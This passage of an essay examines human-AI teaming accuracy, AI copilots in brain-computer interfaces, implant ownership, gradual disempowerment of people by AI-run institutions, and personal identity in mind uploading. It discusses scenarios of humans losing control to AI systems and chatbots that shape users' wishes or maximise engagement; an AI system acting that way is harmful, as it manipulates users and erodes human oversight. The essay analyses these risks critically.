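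Shah offers no performance data, and his conclusion does not follow from these differences. The formula requires only that one partner can correct the other's errors, and partners who work in the same way tend to make the same errors. The people and the AI that together identified 90 per cent of birds did not need shared feelings to do so. His point about time is also out of date, because AI agents now work on one task for hours and keep notes between sessions.

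He is more convincing about design. If people think of the AI as a colleague, they may let it produce a complete answer and then discuss that answer with it, an arrangement that did badly in the meta-analyses. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose work Tong reviews, also prefers tools to teammates, but argues that people can have high levels of both automation and control. A digital camera focuses and steadies the image automatically, while the photographer decides what to photograph. Akata and colleagues could accept this division of labour without giving up their programme. They would then disagree with Shah largely about whether to call such a tool a partner.

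The average result so far does not refute the programme either, since it was a proposal for research into better systems. But researchers will need to compare those systems with the AI alone, because almost any system with a good AI will look like a success if it is compared only with unaided people.

### If the AI keeps improving

The clinical figures give a rough estimate of how accurate an AI can become before doctors stop improving its results. In the study of bowel lesions, doctors corrected 42 per cent of the AI's errors and changed 5.5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI improved from 73 to 95 per cent accuracy and those rates stayed the same, the doctors' corrections would add 2.1 percentage points and their mistakes would remove 5.2. The team would score about 92 per cent, less than the AI alone. The doctors would start to lower accuracy once the AI passed 88 per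 cent. The same calculation puts this threshold at about 88 per cent for spine X-rays and 86 per cent for ulcerative colitis.

These figures suggest that complementarity in checking finished answers can be temporary, as it was in chess. They are not forecasts, because the rates would change. Doctors might learn to overrule a better AI less often, which would help, but the remaining errors might also be harder to spot.

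People would keep an advantage for longer where they have information the machine lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from the 1950s, a formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Similarly, Nadia may know that a guest who ticked "no allergies" on the form was rushed to hospital last summer. This advantage lasts only until somebody gives the assistant those facts, so it depends on how much goes unrecorded.

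Accuracy has meaning only after someone has chosen a goal and decided what counts as a right answer. However accurate the diagnosis, a ninety-year-old patient still has to decide whether she wants the operation. Licklider gave people the job of setting goals, and the experiments do not show that they are losing it, because the researchers set the goals. But people could keep the right to choose goals and still become much less useful in reaching them, which would weaken their bargaining power.

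Human checking also becomes harder to maintain as AI errors become rarer. If an AI is wrong once in a thousand cases, a doctor who sees ten patients a day will meet one of its errors about every hundred working days, so she has little chance to practise catching them. Campagner and colleagues suggest making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, or having the AI give no answer when it is likely to be wrong. Answering first probably helps people stay in practice, but it takes time, and every doctor in their seven studies had already done so.

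A hospital could also require doctors to do some examinations without AI, much as airlines have pilots fly by hand. If the AI does find more growths, doctors would be slightly more likely to miss something in the patients they examined without it, and the hospital would have to decide whether to tell those patients.

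## Who would control a hybrid

A doctor who still does some examinations without AI can stop using it if its advice gets worse. Someone whose implant speaks for her may not be able to stop, and a country whose tax office has run on AI for twenty years may not be able to either. Critics object that merger could hand control to the machines, or to the companies that run them, under a friendlier name. People would lose control without being defeated, because they would belong to hybrids whose decisions they no longer made.

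It is hard to tell who is in charge of a hybrid while its parts agree. If Nadia, the caterer, likes every menu her assistant suggests, the menus look the same whether she is choosing them or merely accepting them. Three tests help distinguish the two cases.

1. When the human and machine parts disagree, whose choice prevails?
2. Can the person tell which part made a choice?
3. Can the person withdraw at a bearable cost?

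A driver with a navigation app passes all three tests. She can ignore its directions, she knows that they come from the app, and if she deletes it she will only get lost now and then. Devices joined more closely to the brain can pass one test and fail another.

### An AI that helps to steer

In September 2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a study by Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, of a brain-computer interface with an AI "copilot". UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the design. Participants wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, without surgery. One program turned these signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. An AI tracked the movements with a camera, inferred what the person was trying to do and helped them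 do it.

Three of the four participants had no impairment, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other they used the robotic arm to move four blocks to new places on a table. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, the AI raised the rate of hitting targets 2.1-fold for the unimpaired participants and 3.9-fold for the paralysed man. He could not do the block task without the AI, but with it he succeeded 93 per cent of the time and took about six and a half minutes.

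These figures show how much the participants depended on the AI. The paralysed man hit 39 targets in the time he would otherwise have needed for ten, so about three-quarters of his hits depended on the AI's help. For the others it was about half. The figures do not show how much the AI decided, and the university's account gives no figure for that. A person can depend completely on help and still choose the goal, as a passenger who needs a taxi to get to the station still chooses the station.

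The first test turns on what happens when the AI guesses wrong. Suppose a system mixes the person's command with the AI's, and gives the AI a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

movement = (1 − *w*) × person's command + *w* × AI's command

The person pushes the cursor left at 10 centimetres a second while the AI pushes it right at the same speed. If the AI's weight, *w*, is 0.3, the cursor goes left at 4 centimetres a second. If *w* is 0.7, it goes right at 4, towards the wrong target. A good system would revise its prediction if she kept pushing left. When both push the same way at the same speed, the two settings give the same result, so an experiment in which the AI usually predicts the target correctly can hardly distinguish them.

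The researchers told participants where to move the cursor and the blocks, so the person and the AI had no reason to pursue different goals. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at Miguel Hernández University, says the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". He also warns that the study had only one patient, no control group and tasks unlike those of daily life. He may be right about control, but the AI had little chance to take it in these tasks. A better test would ask participants to change their minds halfway through a movement, then measure how often and how quickly the system followed.

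People seem to want control even when it reduces performance. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* reports that systems that take over a whole task can outperform direct control by brain signals, but that users preferred more control. Some newer systems let users work at several levels, from steering each movement to naming a goal and leaving the robot to plan. According to *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, giving the robot more autonomy can considerably reduce the user's effort without reducing accuracy. A user who can choose the level, and change it when she likes, has a good claim to be in charge.

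### The piano that played itself

A car crash in 2008 left Nancy Smith, who used to play the piano, paralysed from the neck down. Years later she played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" through a brain implant by imagining that she was playing a keyboard on a screen. It seemed to her that the piano played itself. Richard Andersen, who led the trial, explains in Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* that the system could detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to.

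Smith got the tune she wanted but did not feel that she was playing it. The opposite mistake, feeling that you chose something the AI added, is more worrying. Matt Angle of Paradromics, who thinks AI lets users trade control for speed, asks whether they will find the resulting action foreign or "just begin to feel that that was what they wanted in the first place". If feelings can mislead in both directions, users need other evidence of what they controlled. A device could log what it read from the brain and what the AI added, but few people would want to check the log after every sentence.

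Researchers at the implant company Synchron say, in unpublished work, that they can detect a signal just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen. A device could then correct the mistake before the user knew about it. Most people already accept something similar from a spelling corrector, but they can see the word change, whereas the device might make its correction before there was anything to see.

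One Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak uses the AI chatbot Grok to suggest and draft his replies, which lets him talk at a normal speed. If a friend invited him to a party, the chatbot might offer "I'd love to" and "Sorry, I'm busy". He might want to say that he'll come if his brother isn't going, but pick one of the two because spelling out his own answer would take a minute. He would have chosen the reply, but only from options that left out what he wanted to say. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, fears that a chatbot which mediates everything a person says will gradually shape how that person thinks. If she is right, the second test gets harder to pass over time, because the user's own wishes come to resemble the suggestions.

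### When the maker takes the implant back

Rita Leggett, an Australian, had severe epilepsy from the age of three and barely left the house, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. She joined a trial of an implant from NeuroVista, a US company, that warned people of coming seizures. Contacts on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and software learned the patterns that came before each patient's seizures. A hand-held device then used lights and sounds to warn the patient, who could take medicine or go somewhere safe.

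This implant did well on the first two tests, because it only gave advice and gave it through a separate gadget. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 people who received it, and one of them simply ignored the warnings. Four felt more confident or more in control. "With the device I felt like I could do anything," said Patient 6, who also said that it had become her. (The paper does not name its patients, so she may be Leggett.)

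NeuroVista failed, and in 2013 Leggett had to have the implant removed, although she wanted to keep it. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), a case report co-written by the ethicist Frederic Gilbert, draws on interviews with her over six years. It describes lasting trauma after the removal and says she was "robbed" of abilities she had gained with the device. Leggett says of herself and the device, "We became one," in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* on downes.ca.

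Other patients had quite different experiences. Patient 3 said the device was always beeping and always red, which made her feel she had no control, and she became depressed. Hannah Galvin, who also had a NeuroVista implant, had hoped it would give her back her life after seizures ended her dream of becoming a ballet dancer. She described it as a "weird robot inside me" (Medical Xpress, 2023).

One case report and six interviews cannot show how common either reaction is, but they show that the third test has two requirements. A patient like Galvin needs to be able to get rid of a device, and one like Leggett needs to know that nobody else can take hers away. Anyone who can take it away has power over her, even if they never use it. Suppose a company charges a woman $20 a month for software that predicts her seizures, then raises the price to $2,000. She is free to cancel, but she would probably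 sell her car to keep paying.

Leggett agreed to join a trial that would eventually end, but people give this consent before they know what living with the device will be like. *Consent in flux* argues that removing an implant that works as a tool is no more serious than replacing a broken keyboard, but that some implants become part of how a person acts and thinks. Someone who agreed to give up a tool may find, two years later, that removing it would take away part of how she acts and thinks. BMJ adds that trial agreements do not usually provide for maintaining an implant afterwards, so patients may have to accept its removal even if they want to keep it.

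### Who owns the implant

Several companies may have claims on a patient's pacemaker, unlike her kidney, on which nobody else has a claim. *Patents over ‘technologies’* explains that separate patents can cover parts of the hardware, and that patents or copyright can cover the software. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep such rights once a device and its AI have become part of someone's body.

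*The ethics of explantation* proposes that a person has essentially the same kind of right to an implant as to her original organs if the implant replaces part of her body or does that part's job to a significant degree. This applies even if she received the implant in a clinical trial. Leggett might have used this rule to refuse the operation, though she would have had to argue that predicting seizures counts as a bodily function.

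*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* suggests a different basis for protecting implants. If the extended mind thesis is true, an implant can be part of its user's mind, so a right to mental integrity could protect both the implant and the brain. The rule about organs is probably safer for lawmakers, since a judge can find out what an implant does without first deciding whether the thesis is true.

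Neither right would keep an implant working. Unlike a kidney, Leggett's device needed charging, a working receiver and, eventually, somebody who understood its code. Before a trial begins, a regulator could require the company to set aside money for maintenance and to leave a copy of the code with someone who would release it if the company failed.

A 2024 analysis of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies found that nearly all had complete control over the data users provided, Scientific American reports. Chile and four US states now give special protection to direct recordings of nerve activity. Farahany and Marcello Ienca, an ethicist at the Technical University of Munich, think this is not enough, because a company can combine the recordings with other data and sell what it infers. For example, it might conclude from a customer's headset data and her late-night shopping that she is depressed.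 It is even less clear what should happen to the data after an implant is removed. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, found no study that specifically addressed the legal side of this.

International guidance also exists, including UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology. The recommendation advises governments but does not bind them, so a patient could not use it to stop a company from switching off her implant.

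Farahany and her colleagues want the law to give developers a fiduciary duty to users, a duty to act in their best interests, as a lawyer must for a client. This goes further than privacy because it covers how the AI behaves. A company would breach it by training a chatbot to draft whichever replies kept the user talking longest. But the duty alone would not have saved Leggett's implant, because the company behind it had no money to look after its users.

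### When institutions no longer need people

A society can lose control to machines even if nobody has an implant. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these institutions need human work and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook how much this need matters because we have never seen it absent.

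A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated and healthy, because educated, healthy people earn more. If AI did most of the work and the government taxed AI companies' profits instead, it would lose that reason. Businesses need people as both workers and customers. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Workers who lost their wages would soon have little to spend, so businesses would have less need of them as customers too.

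Deliberate control would weaken at the same time. Strikes don't work against an employer who has stopped needing workers, and a company that got rich by replacing people could spend some of the money persuading voters and politicians to let it continue. This is why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the problem would be enough to stop it. They also point out that even regimes that did terrible things depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A state run by machines might be able to neglect those needs without collapsing.

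Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people would stay comfortable, perhaps on a guaranteed income, but have less and less influence over what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on incentives rather than a measured decline. By their own figures, labour's share of US income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, despite extensive automation. They say earlier machines replaced people in narrow tasks, while AI could replace them in almost all mental work, including any new jobs that appear.

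Pensioners don't fit the theory well. Rich democracies don't need their labour, yet spend heavily on them. Pensioners can vote for this spending, but workers also have reason to support it, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that this happens in societies where other humans still do the work, and that it hasn't been tried in a society where no humans work.

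The three tests are harder to pass at this scale. A tax official may be allowed to overrule the AI's assessment, but if this takes her an hour and her manager counts the cases she closes, the AI's assessment will nearly always stand. The taxpayer receives a letter with the official's signature and cannot tell whether she or the AI decided. After twenty years, the tax office may have nobody left who can assess a return by hand. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs that they think machines will take, so the skill might disappear before the AI can do the work.

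### Thirty seconds of review

Competition could push institutions in this direction even if their leaders saw the danger. Suppose a firm's AI makes a decision in 1 second and human review adds 30 seconds. A rival that uses the same AI but drops the review would decide 31 times as fast.

The firm could hire more reviewers. Thirty working in parallel could check one decision every second, which would match the rival's output but delay each decision by 30 seconds. The delay wouldn't matter to mortgage applicants, but it could be too long in share trading or defence against a cyberattack, and the firm would have thirty extra salaries to pay. Alternatively, the firm could review one decision in a hundred, which would cut the average time to 1.3 seconds but leave the other 99 unchecked.

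Hybrids might do better. If a brain interface let the reviewer do her job in 3 seconds instead of 30, the rival would be 4 times as fast instead of 31. But once the AI needed only a tenth of a second per decision, the hybrid would take 3.1 seconds and the rival 0.1, so the rival would again be 31 times as fast. If machines double in speed every two years, the AI would reach that speed in less than seven years. Hybrids therefore only delay the speed problem, because a faster interface would not shorten the reviewer's own thinking.

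They could escape it if the human part improved decisions enough to be worth waiting for. That seems hard to rely on, because people who check a stronger AI often make its results worse. They could also escape it if every competitor had to wait for a human. Airlines cannot save money by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, because the rules require two. A similar rule could require human review of decisions such as refusing someone medical treatment, although a country that dropped the rule might gain an advantage over those that kept it.

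A rule that kept people in every hybrid would not guarantee that they decided anything. A reviewer who approves 9,000 decisions a day because the law requires human approval could be necessary to the hybrid and still decide almost nothing.

### People who refuse to merge

Kulveit and colleagues write about AI replacing people, but their reasoning also applies to hybrids replacing people. People who refused to merge could lose their value as workers first, and with it the power to strike. They would presumably keep their votes, but if they were a tenth of the population, they would have a tenth of the votes and very little else to bargain with.

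Unmerged people might do fairly well for a while, because hybrids would have unmerged parents and friends, as workers now have retired ones. But workers support pensions partly because they expect to need them, and few hybrids would expect to become unmerged. The exceptions would be those who knew Leggett's story. Anyone whose implant might stop working when its maker went bankrupt would have a selfish reason to keep life bearable for people without implants.

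The Amish in the United States, for example, already do without much of the technology their neighbours use, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed them to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Their way of life depends partly on outside courts that respect it and outside customers who buy their furniture. It also depends on land, which people could no longer afford under absolute disempowerment. An unmerged farmer who grew all her own food would still have to pay property tax on fields that a data centre could use more profitably.

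The freedom to refuse also has to be real. If employers, universities and hospitals all assumed that everyone had an interface, refusing one would mean giving up most careers. The third test therefore applies before a merger as well as after it. A law could forbid employers to demand an implant and require public services to work without one. Making customers pay the same for slower work would be much harder, so unmerged people would probably also need an income that did not depend on competing with hybrids.

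### How much control people need

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this debate misunderstands control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, a person can be in control without directing every machine around her. They also distinguish levels of control, so someone can lose control at a low level and keep it at a level that matters more. For example, a man who wants a robotic arm to move a block to the other end of the table may not care which path the arm takes.

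This explains what was good about Leggett's implant better than the first test does. Nobody disputed that she could overrule the device, but it also let her achieve goals that had been out of reach, so by this definition it gave her more control over her life. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes a woman with severe depression whose implant stimulated her brain whenever it detected signs of her symptoms. Feeling better was presumably a goal she had chosen, even though she did not choose each pulse.

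Still, Chin and colleagues' definition requires that people be able to achieve their goals reliably, and someone who can achieve a goal only while a company stays in business doesn't meet that requirement, as Leggett found out. The definition also requires that people be able to set their goals and change them later. If Farahany is right that a chatbot can shape what its user wants, the user might get everything he asked for and still not meet the definition. Chin and colleagues would accept both points, since they argue that people can lose control through AI far below superhuman ability, even if the AI gains no control itself.

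The second reply is that people will fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios treat technology as developing by its own logic while society slides towards disaster without resisting. He says these scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, the expectation of powerful AI might set off strikes, bans or new political movements long before the AI arrived.

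Jedlička is right that a forecast should include this resistance, and the coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is an early example. He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and organise, and give reasons why they might fail. Timing matters a lot, because a general strike could stop an economy that runs on human work but would hardly affect one that had already replaced its workers. Resistance would also not necessarily make people safer, and Jedlička himself expects the conflict could cause some of the worst disruption.

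Chin and colleagues cite a third reply, that people never had the control they fear losing. This view has some merit. Hardly anyone who buys a cup of coffee could name the farmers, shippers and traders who supplied it, let alone direct them. People also live under laws they did not write and work for companies they do not run. If people can live well this way, they could also live well while depending on machines.

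Kulveit and colleagues also use coffee as an example, but they think the system serves the customer because she has money, and that she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison, since their governments can collect a lot of money without much help from most citizens. Several Gulf monarchies do this and give their people little say in government, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. Norway is also rich in oil but remains a democracy with generous public services. It was a democracy before it found the oil, and most working-age Norwegians still have jobs and pay tax. Norway therefore suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of wealth, but not that they would survive if nobody needed the citizens at all.

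## Whether the person survives a merger

Strong institutions would not help someone who died while becoming a hybrid. The philosopher Susan Schneider, who shares many of the aims of people who want to merge with AI, thinks this could happen without anyone noticing. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a shop in 2045 that sells brain enhancements. One gives the customer a savant's gift for arithmetic, and another the calm of a Zen master. The most ambitious, called Merge, moves all her mental functions to the cloud over five years.

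Schneider objects that the customer may not survive the procedure even if it is medically safe and does everything the shop promises. Philosophers call the features a thing cannot lose without ceasing to exist its "essential properties". A cup can survive losing its handle, but not being ground to powder. If Merge removed one of the customer's essential properties, she would cease to exist, even if a clever and contented being with her memories remained. Turner and Schneider say that knowingly giving up such a property would be "tantamount to suicide".

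### The jewel

Schneider illustrates the objection with Egan's (1995) short story *Learning to Be Me*, in which nearly everyone carries a small computer, the jewel, inside their skull from childhood. The jewel receives the same sights and sounds as the brain. A device called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and adjusts the jewel whenever they differ. Most people "switch" in their early thirties, before their brains decline. Surgeons give the jewel control of the body and remove the brain a week later.

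Schneider asks whether you were the brain or the jewel before the operation. In a Financial Times article quoted in *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be Suicide*, she answers that you can't have been the jewel, because your brain and your consciousness existed alongside it. She also finds it implausible that your consciousness would move to the jewel when the surgeon destroyed your brain. She writes that it is more likely that "you inadvertently killed yourself".

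A defender of the switch could say that there was only ever one person, with a spare. Egan's narrator believes this at fourteen, and compares the jewel to a second kidney. Fourteen years later, he decides to order apples and finds himself ordering pineapples. The teacher has broken down, and he realises that he is the jewel. His wishes had never moved the body, and only seemed to move it because the teacher kept correcting them. When the switch comes, he gets control of the body, and the man he was copied from spends his last week paralysed and terrified.

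The jewel in Egan's story is more than a spare part, because it starts wanting things of its own when it gets out of step with the man. The ending therefore supports Schneider's view that the jewel and the man are two people. It does not support the fear that the jewel is an empty machine, since the jewel is the narrator and has feelings. But Egan could decide that it had them, so the story is an illustration and not evidence. The story does show why asking people who had switched would not settle whether they had survived. The narrator's former wife, Daphne, writes to him after her operation that she is exactly the person she has always been, but a perfect imitation of her would have written the same letter.

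### Four accounts and three operations

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and four answers are especially influential. On the psychological continuity account, you survive if a future person inherits your memories, beliefs and character through a chain of causes. On the living brain account, you are your brain and body, and your thinking can't move to another material. On the soul account, you are something immaterial, and you survive wherever it goes. On the no-self account, which Turner and Schneider trace to the Buddha and David Hume, experiences occur but no underlying person has them.

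These accounts give different verdicts on three operations that Nadia, the caterer, might have.

- A memory implant stores her clients' details and leaves her brain tissue intact.
- Surgeons replace a tenth of her original brain tissue each year with electronics that do the same job, so that none is left after ten years.
- A scanner records her brain and a company makes a digital copy of her mind, while she goes on living.

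| Account | Memory implant | A tenth of the brain a year | Copy while she lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Survives if her memories and character last | Survives on the same condition | Versions of the account disagree |
| Living brain | Survives | Dies, at no obvious date | Only the original is Nadia |
| Soul | Probably survives | Nobody can tell | The original presumably keeps the soul |
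| No self | Nobody to survive or die | Nobody to survive or die | Nobody to survive or die |

The memory implant is the easy case. Turner and Schneider think that memory aids, such as Otto's notebook from the argument for the extended mind, could even strengthen psychological continuity by restoring memories a person would otherwise lose. They are less sure about a variant of the psychological continuity account on which a person must also connect her memories into a story of her life. A lifelog, such as a visual diary made by a camera worn round the neck, can supply much of that story for her. It is unclear whether this helps her to be one person or replaces part of what she must do herself to be one.

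Copying is the hardest case for the psychological account. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from Schneider's book *Artificial You*, discusses Jake Sullivan, the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but when the scan ends he is still in the old one. The android gets his possessions and legal identity, and Jake goes to a colony on the moon to live out the rest of his life.

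If having the right psychological pattern were enough, the patient and the android would both be Jake, and so would be the same person, but only one of them has a tumour. Schneider considers adding the requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. This correctly picks out the patient, but it also means that nobody survives by being scanned and uploaded. The philosopher Derek Parfit added a different condition, that the continuity must not branch. Taken strictly, this means that Jake stops existing as soon as there are two candidates, which is odd when the patient has only had a scan.

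Advocates of merging often say that the mind is a program, which could run on a brain or a computer. Turner and Schneider reply that a program is abstract, like an equation, while minds exist in time and make things happen. But a running copy of a program also exists in time and can move a robot's arm, so their reply doesn't rule out that the mind is a running program. If there are two running copies, though, the comparison with software doesn't help decide which one is the original person.

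The no-self account avoids these problems but faces an objection of its own. *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity* (Coseru, 2024) describes a school of Buddhists, the Personalists, who objected that if there were no persons, nobody could ever kill anyone. They held that persons are real, though neither identical to nor different from their bodies and thoughts.

### Parfit's spectrum

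On the living brain account, the ten-year replacement kills Nadia, but it is hard to say when. In TNW's *Implanting AI chips in your mind could cause you to lose yourself* (2019), Schneider said that a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact", and that putting the limit at 15 or 75 per cent would seem equally arbitrary.

Parfit built an argument on this difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a range of operations on himself. In the mildest, surgeons replace a few of his cells, and he wakes up slightly more like the film star Greta Garbo. Each later operation replaces more of his body and brain and gives the resulting person more of her memories and character. In the last, they destroy him and build an exact replica of Garbo at thirty. Parfit obviously survives the first operation but not the last.

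Either a sharp line falls somewhere in the range, so that a few cells make the difference between life and death, or some cases in the middle have no definite answer. Parfit found the sharp line very hard to believe. He concluded that anyone who knew all the facts about the cells and memories in a middle case would have nothing left to learn. Asking whether the patient was really Parfit would be asking how to use a word. Weir (2024) makes the same point in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* about whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before.

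Someone who believes in souls can accept a sharp line between surviving a merger and not surviving it, since a soul is either present or absent. Parfit thought there were no souls, and his argument is only as persuasive as that premise.

Parfit then argued that identity is not what matters. Suppose a company moves Nadia's mind onto one computer. If survival requires only psychological continuity without branching, she survives. If a technician also loads her mind onto a second computer, the continuity branches, and neither upload is Nadia. But the first upload is exactly as it would have been without the second, and Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" He concluded that Nadia has lost nothing worth caring about, because she should care whether somebody will have her memories, plans and character, not whether that person will be her.

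### Weir's dilemma

Parfit's conclusion is awkward for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human ability. Many hope to become posthuman, that is, so enhanced that they are no longer clearly human. Weir argues that their usual argument depends on two incompatible views of identity.

1. The usual reason for wanting to become posthuman is that you will escape death and enjoy a far better life.
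2. This is a good reason only if it matters a great deal that the posthuman will be you.
3. If Parfit is right, it matters that much only on the intuitive view, on which identity is a further fact beyond your cells and your psychology.
4. The usual reason for thinking that you would survive is that you are a pattern, which a computer could preserve. This assumes that there is no further fact.
5. The two views can't both be true, so the reason for wanting to become posthuman undermines the reason for thinking it possible.

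Transhumanists could keep the pattern view and deny the third step. Ernest Sosa compares the case to someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is a solid with six square faces. This person should come to value such solids rather than lose interest in cubes. Weir answers with someone who values amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness, then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. That person can reasonably lose interest. Weir's comparison is better for people who had assumed they were something like a soul, but weaker for people who never assumed this, since they had no such belief to lose.

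David Lewis proposed that if Nadia's mind will go onto two computers, two people have shared her body all along, and both survive. If somebody then destroys the second computer, one of the two people dies, although someone psychologically continuous with her lives on in the first. As Lewis admitted, wanting to survive is therefore still different from wanting psychological continuity. Mark Johnston thinks identity does matter, except in a few bizarre cases that may never happen. Having your mind uploaded twice is the kind of case he means, which is a problem for transhumanists.

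Transhumanists could instead adopt the intuitive view. Survival would then matter as much as people usually think, but no scan of Nadia's cells or memories could show whether she had survived. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent AI will work it out. Weir replies that more computing power would not help, because we lack data about souls, or whatever else the further fact consists in. Transhumanists would also have to rely on engineers for their survival, whereas religious believers who hold the intuitive view can trust God to get them to the next world.

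### Does a follower of Parfit have reason to merge?

A transhumanist could also give up on survival and value continuity for its own sake. Weir thinks few people would find this attractive, and would rather live on through children and philosophy articles.

But if Parfit is right, ordinary survival is also just continuity. Only memories, plans and character connect Nadia today to Nadia next year, yet she still has reason to look after her future self, for example by going to the dentist. Whatever concern makes sense for Nadia next year should also make sense for an upload connected just as closely to Nadia today.

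How much reason she has to merge then depends on the alternative. If she is 85 and has a month to live, death will soon end that continuity, while a conscious upload with most of her memories and character would preserve much of it. If she is 35 and healthy, staying as she is offers decades of close continuity, and a merger that expanded her intelligence a millionfold, as Kurzweil expects, might leave very little of her present character. So a follower of Parfit could reasonably accept uploading as a last resort and refuse a radical merger before then. This partly matches Weir's view that anyone who values continuity should prefer enhancements that change people as little as possible.

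A follower of Parfit would also be in less of a hurry to merge. Parfit wrote that his death seemed "to disappear" once he described it as the absence of certain connections between experiences. Someone who feels this way would value an escape from death less.

Weir's dilemma is about merging for one's own benefit, but Altman wanted a merge to prevent a conflict, and people sometimes risk their lives to protect others. If merging would prevent a war with AI, someone could choose it for her children's sake without expecting to survive it. The objection from identity would then be about a risk she might accept, but she would still need a reason to think that merging would prevent the war.

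### One per cent at a time

David Chalmers, co-author of the paper on the extended mind, argues that people could survive uploading whichever theory of identity is true. In Weir's account of the argument, surgeons first replace 1 per cent of your brain with a circuit that does the same job. You survive, because otherwise the everyday death of brain cells might be killing you without your knowledge. The second replacement is much like the first, so you survive that too, and so on up to 100 per cent. Chalmers adds that if you would survive this process over years, it is hard to see why you wouldn't survive it over minutes.

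Weir objects that a person could probably also survive having 1 per cent of their brain replaced by a Lego brick, but nobody could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, Chalmers's circuits perform the functions of the cells they replace, but this difference supports his argument only if preserving those functions preserves the person, which is what he set out to prove.

Parfit's spectrum suggests a similar doubt. Each operation differs only slightly from the one before, yet the last patient is a replica of Greta Garbo, so small steps alone can't guarantee survival. In Chalmers's version, the patient's memories and character stay the same throughout. This will reassure people who already accept the psychological account, but not those who think the patient is her brain.

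Chalmers says most people would come to regard gradual uploading as survival, since they would not believe it was killing their friends and families. But a replica would convince them just as well. In Egan's story, the narrator's parents kept their switch from him for three years, and he noticed nothing.

Another reply is that ordinary life already changes people as much as a merger would. Kurzweil, quoted by Nautilus, says even neurons replace all their molecules within a month, and compares himself to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks. The narrator of Egan's story looks back twenty years and finds his earlier selves "as good as dead", which hardly bothers him.

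The speed of a merger affects whether the person survives it. Suppose Nadia loses a twentieth of her memories, plans and habits each year and gains new ones. After fifty years she has only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, of what she started with. On Parfit's account she is psychologically continuous throughout, because continuity is a chain of strong links and each link holds. If a merger changed her that much in an afternoon, the chain would have one very weak link. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu similarly say that a sudden merger of two people's minds could be a kind of death, while a gradual one might preserve the person.

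Ordinary life is much weaker evidence that a person could survive a change of material. A living neuron replaces its own molecules and survives, whereas a surgeon who replaces the neuron with a chip removes the cell. Coseru thinks of organisms as processes rather than things, so identity is compatible with change, and a person can grow old and still be the same person. But Coseru also doubts that machines which depend on factories and power grids could maintain themselves as living things do, so this view gives little reason to think that a person would survive having their brain turned into electronics.

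### Whether experience would continue

The jewel in Egan's story was conscious but was not the man it replaced. A merger might also leave no conscious being behind. Schneider warns that if chips can't support consciousness, a patient could become what philosophers call a "zombie", a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing.

Chalmers argued against the possibility that replacing a person's neurons with equivalent chips would end his experience in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Suppose surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals, and the finished electronic brain has no experience. His experience either faded or vanished all at once when the surgeons replaced a single neuron. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that one neuron could make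 so much difference.

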